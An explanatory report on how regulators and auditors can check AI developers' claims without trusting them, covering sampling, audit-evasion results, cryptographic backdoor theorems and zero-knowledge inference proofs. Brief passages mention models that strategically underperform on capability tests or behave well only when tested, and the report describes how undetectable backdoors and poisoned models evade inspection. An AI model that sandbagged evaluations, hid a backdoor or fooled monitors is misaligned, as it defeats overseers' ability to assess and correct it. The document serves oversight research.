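# Overseeing AI Without Trusting Its Developer

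## What an overseer takes on trust from an AI developer

AI oversight means checking, from outside a company, what its AI systems can do and how the company runs them. Regulators, independent auditors and business customers do this work, and foreign governments would do it too under proposed international agreements. Nearly all of them depend on information from the developer, which usually runs the tests, writes the report, operates the servers and decides who may look at what. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, meaning they could send a system inputs and see its outputs, as any customer can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, rates self-reported test results as highly feasible to collect but says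 they give "very little confidence" by themselves.

A company's assurances can be false because it is lying or mistaken. An overseer needs to know which guarantees would hold in either case, and whom it would have to rely on instead of the company.

### The parties

The developer is the organization that trains a model and makes claims about it. Training produces the weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone who loads that file onto suitable chips can run the model. The host is whoever runs the machines on which the model answers requests. The developer is often also the host, but it may rent machines from a cloud provider, and some firms resell access to models that others built. The model commonly runs within an agent framework, software that gives it tools, memory and permissions (to search the web or send email, for example) and usually writes the log of what it did. The chip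 vendor designs the processors and installs a secret key in some of them. An auditor examines the system on other people's behalf, and a user sends it requests. An overseer is anyone outside the developer who needs to check a claim.

These roles need separate names because each offers different ways to cheat. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, observes that when the user is neither the developer nor the host, each party distrusts the others. For example, the developer fears that the host will copy its weights. *VET Your Agent* (2025) treats the host as the main adversary. The host can swap the model for another, alter its inputs, fabricate or withhold its outputs, or disclose only the flattering results, and an honest developer might not know.

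### Adversarial and mistaken developers

An adversarial developer will deceive the overseer if it can, while a mistaken developer believes its own false claim. Financial auditors make much the same distinction between fraud and error. Brundage and colleagues apply it to AI and expect the cheaper kinds of audit to catch some errors but to be much less likely to catch intentional deception.

In a well-documented case of error at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, users complained in August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. Three separate faults were responsible. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports the company's admission that it took too long to notice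 the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes the difficulty of running the service on three different hardware platforms. The company was also slow to establish the extent of the damage. On September 12, five days before closing the case, staff added another model, Opus 3, to the list for one of the faults, according to the incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

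Anthropic said that bugs alone had made its models' answers worse, and that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison 2025). This is probably true, but customers saw only that the answers were worse, and could not have told a bug from a deliberate cut in quality to save resources.

The distinction between error and deceit matters because evidence that works well against one may be useless against the other. If a developer is honest but careless, its own logs are about the best evidence available, since someone can read them and find the fault, but an adversarial developer could have falsified them. Even a flawless cryptographic proof that a test produced a certain score doesn't help if the honest people who designed the test measured the wrong thing.

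Honest error and deceit can also occur in the same company. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a paper on cloud storage by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes a provider that loses a customer's data by accident and then hides the loss to protect its reputation. An AI developer could likewise make a mistake and then hide it. Or an engineer might mislead the executives, who then repeat the falsehood to a regulator in good faith.

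### One statement, four claims

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that model M passed a test for a dangerous capability, and that M is the model users now have access to. The test measures skill at breaking into computer systems, and a model passes by scoring below some limit. A regulator who acts on this report is relying on at least four claims, two of which the developer may never have put in writing.

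The identity claim is that an answer or test score came from M, meaning these weights with these settings. A host could falsify it on purpose by sending users to a cheaper model under M's name, or by accident, as when Claude requests went to the wrong servers. The best evidence of false identity claims in the market concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (a model as sold by one service) from three of these services, and 11 failed a check of whether the answers matched the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and around 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch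 does not establish what the operator intended. The study did not measure how often developers misdescribe their own models, and nobody else has measured that in this way.

The evaluation claim is that M got this score under these conditions, and the score depends heavily on the conditions. A test for a dangerous capability is unusual because the developer wants a low score, which makes cheating easy. The developer can ask the questions badly, withhold tools that a real attacker would have, or stop early. An honest team that is bad at eliciting a model's abilities will get the same low score, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the most basic audit they propose would miss capabilities that take sophisticated effort to elicit. They also expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically, in which case the developer itself could be deceived. A product may also behave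 well only during the test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation for the legal site Lawfare, discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

The process claim is that a stated safeguard ran. For example, the developer might tell the regulator that a filter screens every request to M for signs of an attempted break-in. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) points out that a "negligent or malicious" developer can return a response that never went through the filter, or that went through a modified version of it, and the user can't tell from the response. Negligence can be as simple as relaxing a threshold, swapping one classifier for another, or changing the routing for some users at certain hours. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift,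 and it can make a statement that was true last month false even though M's weights haven't changed.

The completeness claim is that the developer left out nothing relevant. M will have related systems, such as earlier and later checkpoints (saved versions from training), variants for particular customers, research models, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of M can be accurate and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, an error that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A deceitful developer might run the test five times and submit the most convenient result, or keep a version without safeguards off the list. At an honest company, the people who write to the regulator may not know what a research team switched on last week. The completeness claim also covers computing power, where Gloria Z counts both undeclared chips and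 declared chips that do some hidden work.

Completeness is the hardest of the four claims to check. For an identity, evaluation or process claim, the overseer can at least ask for a particular record and test it, but no record can show by itself that no other records exist.

### The basic tools

Proposals for checking such claims draw on a small stock of tools, most of them much older than modern AI.

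A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single digit of M's weights changes the hash, and for a good formula nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. It is commonly a hash of the file mixed with some random digits, which prevent outsiders from confirming a guess at the contents. A developer that publishes a commitment for M in January cannot present other weights as M in June to anyone who checks them against it. But the commitment does not show that M ever ran, and *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training jobs, makes the same point about its own hashes.

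A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. It establishes who vouched for the file, but not whether the machines are running it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the signature covers the original weights, but the machines run a quantized copy, in which the numbers are rounded to save memory.

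A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host cannot read or change as long as the hardware works as designed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes the protection against sophisticated physical attacks as typically limited. An overseer should plan on that basis, even though RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a commercial firm's description of such hardware as tamper-proof against physical access.

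An attestation is a report, signed with a chip's built-in key, that identifies the software loaded on the chip. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes including hashes of the model's weights and the test code in the report, which would tie a score to that model and to an approved version of the test.

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything else about it. A developer could use one to show that the weights it had committed to gave a certain answer, while keeping the weights secret. The obstacle has been time, since producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer, though *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the gap has been closing.

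Recomputation means running the same computation again on machines the overseer trusts and comparing the results. This is awkward in practice because the same model can give different outputs for the same input if the chips just add numbers in a different order.

### Where the trust goes

Each of these tools works only if certain other things behave correctly, and together those things make up the trusted computing base. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, limits the term to the hardware, firmware and software that jointly enforce a security policy. For oversight, the base also has to include people, such as those who guard the keys or review the code. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because a component belongs to the base if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not it deserves confidence.

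If the regulator accepts a letter from the developer about M, it must trust the whole company and its host. If an independent auditor tests M over the internet, the regulator depends on the auditor instead of the developer's testing staff, but it still depends on the host to have connected the auditor to M and not to a tamer model. If the test runs inside an enclave, the regulator mostly stops depending on the host but starts depending on the chip vendor. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds the vendor's keys, or who can certify new ones, could in principle produce a valid attestation without having the chip. A zero-knowledge proof can show that committed weights gave a certain answer without relying on a chip vendor. The regulator must still trust the mathematics, the software that checks the proof, and whatever connects the commitment to the model that the testers examined.

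So trust minimization, as engineers call this effort, moves or narrows trust but seldom removes it. Moving trust from M's developer to a chip vendor can still be worthwhile, because the vendor has much less at stake in M's score. Between rival governments, the same move might achieve very little, because the vendor and the developer may answer to the same state. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors from one country is likely unacceptable in that setting.

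Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits and list what auditors must still assume at each. These assumptions narrow as the level rises. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third, they assume only that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Even the fourth level, which the group considered infeasible in January 2026, would be vulnerable to evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and to undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

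### Checking a random sample

Re-running or proving everything that M does would usually cost too much, so many schemes check a few items at random. The arithmetic is short. If a fraction p of the items is false, one random pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one false item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

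With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance that every pick misses is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%.

The number of checks depends on the rate of cheating and on how sure the overseer wants to be, not on the total number of items. *IMMACULATE* (2026) emphasizes that this makes sampling attractive for a service that handles billions of requests a day. Ateniese and colleagues used the same reasoning for stored files. If a server has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks will expose the corruption more than 99% of the time.

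The formula holds only if a check always detects a false item. If checks miss some, the sample must be larger. In an example from *IMMACULATE*, the host cheats on 10% of requests but the check catches a false response only 1% of the time, so p effectively falls to 0.1%, and 95% confidence takes about 3,000 checks. The items must also be picked independently. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that requests packed into a single proof share one draw, so a hundred of them may count as one check.

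Rare cheating is a more serious problem for sampling. If one response in a million is false, 300 random checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding a false one. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* gives the example of an attacker who alters one block of a model's weights. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks, and a 95% chance of finding the altered one requires checking 95% of them. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a host that routinely replaces M to save money, but unlikely to catch a developer that switches off a safeguard once, for one customer.

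All of this assumes that the developer cannot tell which items the overseer will check. If it can, it makes those items honest, and the chance of detection drops to zero however large n is. The usual remedy is for the developer to commit to its complete record before anyone draws the random numbers that select the sample. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proves that its bound holds even against a cheater who knows the selection policy in advance, because the draw uses fresh randomness after the commitment has fixed the record. This protects checks on an existing record, but not an auditor who sends M live test questions from an account the host recognizes, since the host can choose which model to use before it answers.

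## Mathematical limits on what testing a model can show

Suppose that the host connects the auditor to the real M. The auditor asks as many questions as the budget allows, and M behaves well on all of them. Several groups have proved theorems about how little the regulator can conclude from this. Each theorem rests on assumptions, some of which do not match the situation of a real AI company.

### Rare behavior

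In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only under a hidden condition, called a trigger, and otherwise gives the same answers as a safe model. The trigger may be accidental. In one of the paper's examples, the makers of a self-driving car test it on data with hardly any snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region.

Let ε be the share of test questions that hit the trigger, δ the share of real requests that hit it, and L the extra harm when it fires, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor draws m test questions at random, cannot see real use, and estimates how risky the model will be. Srivastava proves that for either the safe model or its unsafe twin, the average error of this estimate is at least

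(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose L is 1 and the trigger appears in one test question in 1,000 but in half of real requests. After 100 questions, the error is at least 11 percentage points no matter how the auditor analyzes the answers, because the auditor has probably not seen the trigger yet and the two models look identical until then. After 1,000 questions the bound falls below 5 points, and after about 3,000 the auditor has a 95% chance of having seen the trigger.

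A skilled tester chooses each question based on earlier answers instead of drawing questions at random. Srivastava shows that this gives no advantage in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered so evenly that every question has the same chance of hitting one. The guaranteed error is much smaller here, at (εL/4)(1 − mε), because the behavior is as rare in use as in testing. Real faults probably cluster more than this, so a tester can often use one odd answer to decide where to look next. How much adaptive testing helps with less contrived models is still an open question.

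Srivastava also proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest operator can hold a secret that makes every real request a trigger, while no efficient tester without the secret can find any triggers. The result does not hold if the tester can compute the function that defines the trigger.

A fairly obvious remedy for ordinary rare behavior is to sample real requests. An auditor who could do this would encounter the trigger at rate δ, and in the example above a few requests would be enough.

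### Providers that treat the auditor differently

A second group of results drops the assumption that the provider is honest with the auditor. These results mostly concern systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, because the mathematics is more manageable.

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but blames their shoes. A customer who gets one decision and one explanation can never expose the lie, because some innocent rule would always have produced the same decision. If two customers differ only in a feature the service must not use, and they get different decisions, they can show that the service uses that feature. But only checking every possible input is certain to find such a pair.

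In practice the search can be much shorter. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks to rate the credit risk of German bank customers. The rating changed 4.25% of the time when they altered all four of a customer's protected features at once, and 0.27% of the time when they altered only the sex/status feature. By the usual sampling formula, finding a contradiction with 99% probability would take a little over 100 attempts in the first case and about 1,700 in the second.

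A provider might also pass an audit honestly and change the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that it must keep giving the same answers to questions the auditor has already asked, since the auditor could repeat them, but that it may change everything else. They measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the share of one group that gets a yes minus the share of the other group that does. If the provider's type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the audited answers carry no information about the rest. After the audit the gap could lie anywhere in a range of width

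2 − (a + b)

where a and b are the fractions of the two groups that the auditor asked about. An auditor who has checked 10% of each group has narrowed the range from 2 to 1.8. Which members of the groups the auditor picked makes no difference, so no strategy beats random sampling. In experiments on three datasets, the most flexible models came close to the maximum range on two of them, while simple linear models left much less room on the larger datasets.

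The provider may also change its answers during the audit, which is easier if the regulator has to announce the audit in advance. One defense is to compare the answers with those a competent system would give. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this defense fails if the provider knows which answers the auditor will accept as plausible, as it would if the auditor used a public benchmark. The provider can then always give answers that look both plausible and fair, if any such answers exist.

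Private reference data works better, but how much better depends on the task. When the system had to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, the amount of unfairness a provider could hide fell to zero as the auditor's sample grew. Most people agree on what a smile is, so altered answers are easy to notice. On the other tasks, which included predicting from census data whether someone had a job, the provider could still hide some unfairness even when the sample reached 5,000.

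Companies sometimes tailor what regulators see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. The paper also shows that in a small audit of 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, altering two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point.

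One proposed remedy is to make the provider answer many more questions than the auditor will look at. The auditor fetches the answers it wants by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing which one. It also plants a few questions to which it already knows the provider's normal answers. Each retrieval takes only about 28 milliseconds for a database of 128 mebibytes.

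In simulations, the method often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheat. But for one dataset, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the total, the chance stayed very small even with 50 planted questions. The doubling is also less certain than it looks, because the underlying theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass the audit but does not prove that a cheat needs that many.

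### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even an auditor who is sure of talking to the real M may be unable to uncover hidden misbehavior by searching harder or reading the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known result of this kind. It defines a backdoor as a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control a model's output by slightly changing its input. In one example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then sell guaranteed approvals to customers, who would only have to adjust a few details of their applications.

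Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results, which differ in what the inspector is allowed to see.

The black-box result applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If they do exist, any model can have a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect from inputs and outputs. The tester cannot find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ, because finding one would amount to forging a digital signature. More testing eventually helps to find ordinary rare behavior,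 but no feasible amount of testing would reveal this backdoor. Someone who held the weights might well notice the added components, since the construction isn't designed to hide them, but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box result is stronger but much narrower. Even an inspector who has the weights, architecture and training data cannot efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training and otherwise trains the model honestly. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer that learn from randomly generated features. For one type of network, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and for another it makes a different hardness assumption.

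With this second kind of backdoor, anyone who sees one manipulated input alongside the original can work out how to manipulate others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice version, an outsider without the key can efficiently fool the model at least as well as the key's owner can. If so, the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no advantage over outsiders.

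### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks of any depth, with the large condition that the developer routinely obfuscates its models before release. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it works as before but nobody can understand how. The proof assumes one-way functions and a powerful form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. For language models, it also assumes a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text.

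Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. The theorem also applies only to obfuscated weights, so a regulator could avoid the problem simply by refusing to accept them.

Bogdanov and colleagues show, without using obfuscation, that the trainer of certain deep networks can plant a secret and use it to turn any input into a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. The result covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

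The tampered and honest models are so close statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power and a full copy of the weights could barely tell them apart. Such an inspector could find the colliding pairs by brute force, but honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one would prove little. The models become statistically closer as the first layer compresses more. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with pictures of clothing. Developers of commercial language models normally train the first layer instead of freezing it at random, so the theorem does not cover those models as they stand.

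### Thompson's compiler

The worry behind these theorems is older than modern AI. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor when it translates the program that checks passwords. It also builds this behavior into any new copy of itself, so the behavior survives even when a reviewer could read all the source code and find no trace of it. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code that you did not totally create yourself, and that no amount of checking the source code will protect you.

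Similarly, in the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the training code and data can be clean while the fault lies in the random numbers used in training. A supplier or a rogue engineer could have tampered with those numbers without an honest developer's knowledge.

### Removing what nobody can find

An overseer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a defense called smoothing, which averages the model's answers to several copies of an input, each with random noise added. Small changes to the input then hardly affect the result, whatever the model's maker intended. The defense needs only a fixed number of extra queries and no access to the weights. But it protects only against changes smaller than the noise, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers. How to add noise is also clearer for a photograph or a loan amount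 than for a paragraph of text.

The developer could also prove that it trained the model exactly as agreed. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the overseer could supply. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and they think it suits only a customer who specifies the training and rents the computing power. M's regulator did not design M's training, and a proof that the developer followed its own procedure gives little assurance if the procedure is the problem. Further training on clean data is not guaranteed to fix the model either, since any network has an equivalent version that the standard training method leaves unchanged.

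### More access, and likelier developers

Many researchers conclude that auditors need more than black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued this in 2024 in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With the weights, auditors can attack a model more effectively, study its internal workings and retrain it to see what it can do. Documents about how the developer built the model help auditors decide where to look.

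*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. It describes intermediate levels of access, including one that lets auditors run any analysis on a model but not copy it. This would address a developer's main objection, the risk of theft.

Srivastava's analysis suggests what access to a model's internals could add. Auditors could use a probe that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the trigger has fired. If they know the probe's error rates, they can correct for them and estimate how often the trigger fires in real use. The probe's quality is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of normal cases it clears, minus one. Halving that quality roughly quadruples the number of samples auditors need. But measuring the error rates is hard for a behavior that nobody has yet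 seen.

Tlaie and Farrell go too far when they suggest that inspecting a model's internals can expose stealthy tampering in general. The white-box theorems rule that out for some kinds of network. For today's large language models, nobody has proved that inspection must fail or shown that it reliably works. Deeper access still seems well worth having, because most developers are not like the adversary in the theorems.

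Those theorems show that a perfect deception is possible, but not how often anyone would attempt it. In their 2024 paper, Godinot and colleagues call a fully adversarial platform unlikely in practice, since a company also needs its model to be accurate. A company trying to mislead a regulator would probably choose something simpler than a cryptographic backdoor, such as leaving out a bad result. The limit on finding rare behavior matters more for ordinary oversight because it applies to honest developers too.

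Better evidence about M's identity would solve only part of this. If the regulator could get proof that every answer came from the committed weights, the host could no longer show the auditor one model and the public another. But a commitment published in January also fixes M's hidden faults, and a valid proof in June shows only that the same weights produced the answer. The proof can therefore be valid even if M is dangerous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between checking that a program ran as claimed and checking that it does what people intended.

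## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model gave an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs can prove that M's committed weights produced an answer, but the computation they require long limited them to models much smaller than commercial ones. In November 2026 Anthropic published a prototype that handles a model with 400 billion parameters, and later that month an independent researcher proposed proving only a random sample of the computation. Neither is ready for everyday use.

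### From commitment to proof

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. A plain hash would fix the file, but it is hard to prove anything about a file from its hash alone. So the developer encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that if two rows of weights differ in a single number, their encoded versions differ in most positions. It then hashes the encoded pieces in a tree and publishes the value at the top as the commitment. Later it can reveal any piece and show that the piece belongs to the tree.

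When a user sends a prompt, the host runs the model and returns the answer as usual. Afterwards, the developer's proving software repeats the computation, keeps the intermediate results that an ordinary run throws away, and commits to them as well. It must then respond to queries about random combinations of all these numbers. If any step doesn't follow from the one before, the responses will almost certainly be inconsistent.

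An overseer could pick the questions, but then every check would need a live exchange with the developer. Most systems derive the questions by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir method. The prover can't predict the hash, so it has to fix its numbers before it knows the questions. It can still change something trivial and hash again to try for easier questions, so designers have to allow for a great many such attempts.

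The proof is a file that anyone can check at any later time against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. An enclave can tie answers to weights with far less computation, but the person checking has to trust the chip vendor. Re-running the model or comparing fingerprints of its internal activity also takes less computation, but requires access to the weights.

### Why checking takes less work than computing

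Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A server that makes a mistake or cheats might instead return a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

To test whether C equals AB without repeating the multiplication, the checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and treats them as a column r. Multiplying B by r gives (27, 37), and multiplying A by that gives (101, 229). Multiplying C by r gives (101, 231). If C were AB, the two results would match, so C is wrong.

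In this example the two results differ by the second random number, so the checker misses the error only if that number is zero. If it draws each number at random from a million possible values, its chance of missing any given error is at most one in a million. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this check in the 1970s. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes about 3n². For n = 10,000, that is a trillion multiplications compared with 300 million.

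Freivalds's checker still has to read all three matrices, so it can't be used if B holds a developer's secret weights. In a modern system, the prover computes the random combination itself, and the verifier tests the result by opening a few random positions in the encoded weights, which would probably reveal a false value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handles much of the rest with sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s that reduces a claim about a sum of many terms to a claim about a single random point. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For steps that are not multiplications, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a fixed public table.

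### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The work needed for a proof grows with this smaller number.

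*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the prototype's running times and proof size. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100 (an Nvidia data-center chip) with 24 CPU cores can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request, the longest that FlashProve accepts, is 18.78 MB, thousands of times larger than the text. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one, and requires no GPU or copy of the weights.

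The figure of 110 tokens a second applies to batches of 24 requests, and a batch takes a little under four minutes. A request proved by itself runs at only 17 tokens a second (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so it would take about one minute. The only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, which is more than 5,000 times slower than the batched rate (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

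Proving still takes much more GPU time than running the model. Anthropic's baseline was vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes this baseline as prefill, the stage in which a server reads text that already exists. Writing new text takes more GPU time per token, so the multiple for a typical conversation is probably somewhat lower.

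The limit of 16 million requests comes from the way the commitment hides the weights. Solberg gives it as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. Song explains that, in general, if every proof reveals a few positions of the same encoded weights, someone who collects enough proofs can reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore has to make a new commitment before that point, and a regulator would want proof that the new commitment is to the same weights.

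### How much of a reply one proof covers

Solberg explains that, by default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one right after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. It shows that this token was the committed model's highest-scoring choice given everything before it. News reports overstate this when they say the proof shows that the model wrote the reply. Solberg has a competing system, but the account is specific and credits FlashProve's strengths.

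Nearly all of the 110 tokens a second in the speed figure are context. In the default setting, a batch of 24 proofs checks only 24 token choices in about 221 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than whether the token was the model's top choice.

FlashProve also doesn't check sampling. Chat services usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates instead of always taking the top one, so a host that controls the random numbers could steer a reply without choosing an implausible token. A shortened reply also passes, since the verifier can't tell it from one that was always short, so the host could cut off a warning at the end of M's answer.

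Other systems make different compromises. Solberg's Sable covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and sampling from a seed the server did not choose. DeepProve, from 2026, also proves every token a model generates for a prompt. The earlier zkGPT proves inference for the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic used Claude to help build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, as Constantin reports, the team stated and proved the main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved that the protocol accepts honest proofs (completeness), accepts false claims only with very small probability (soundness), and reveals nothing about the weights (zero knowledge).

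These theorems are about the protocol, not the programs that people run. The release includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is a much faster C++ program for daily use. Nobody has proved it correct, though it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone also has to read the Lean statements and check that they mean what people think they mean.

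The proving program has no formal guarantee, but this matters less to an overseer than to the developer, because a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim. It could still leak the weights or fail to produce a proof for an answer the committed model did give. The code and specification are public, so a regulator who distrusts the fast verifier can use the Lean one or commission another.

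### Proving in integers, serving in floating point

FlashProve does not prove the computation a normal server performs. Servers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the result can depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order changes with the chip, the software and the number of other requests the server is handling, so the model has no single correct output to prove.

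FlashProve and most of its predecessors avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so every step has exactly one right answer. But the replacement is a slightly different model. Solberg reports that on two sets of text, the top choice of FlashProve's integer version differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Some of this difference presumably comes from the 4-bit weights the team started with, not from the switch to integers.

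Small differences add up because each token affects everything after it. If a served model and its integer version disagree independently at 6.8% of positions, a ten-token reply has about an even chance of matching throughout. A provider that serves one version and proves the other will therefore sometimes give an honest answer that it can't prove at the strict standard. Song points out that these failures also leak information, since they depend on the model's hidden internal numbers. If one reply in a million fails, someone who sends about a million requests can learn something from the pattern.

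The straightforward solution is to serve the integer model, as Solberg proposes. On one Nvidia workstation GPU, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove the computation of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B on a 4,096-token sequence. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

The integer version's top choice matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions, but many of the disagreements are probably between equally good words. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems. The larger drawback for a company like M's developer is that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open models and for auditors. The proofs are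 also large, at 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens.

The difference between the two arithmetics matters to a regulator because a proved test score for the integer version of M applies only to that version. If the public gets the floating-point version, someone has to show that the two behave alike. They probably do for ordinary questions. But Song cites research in which a poisoned model turns otherwise harmless rounding differences between systems into different outputs. An adversarial developer could use such a model to behave well when tested in integer arithmetic and badly when the public uses it in floating point.

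### Spot-checking the served arithmetic

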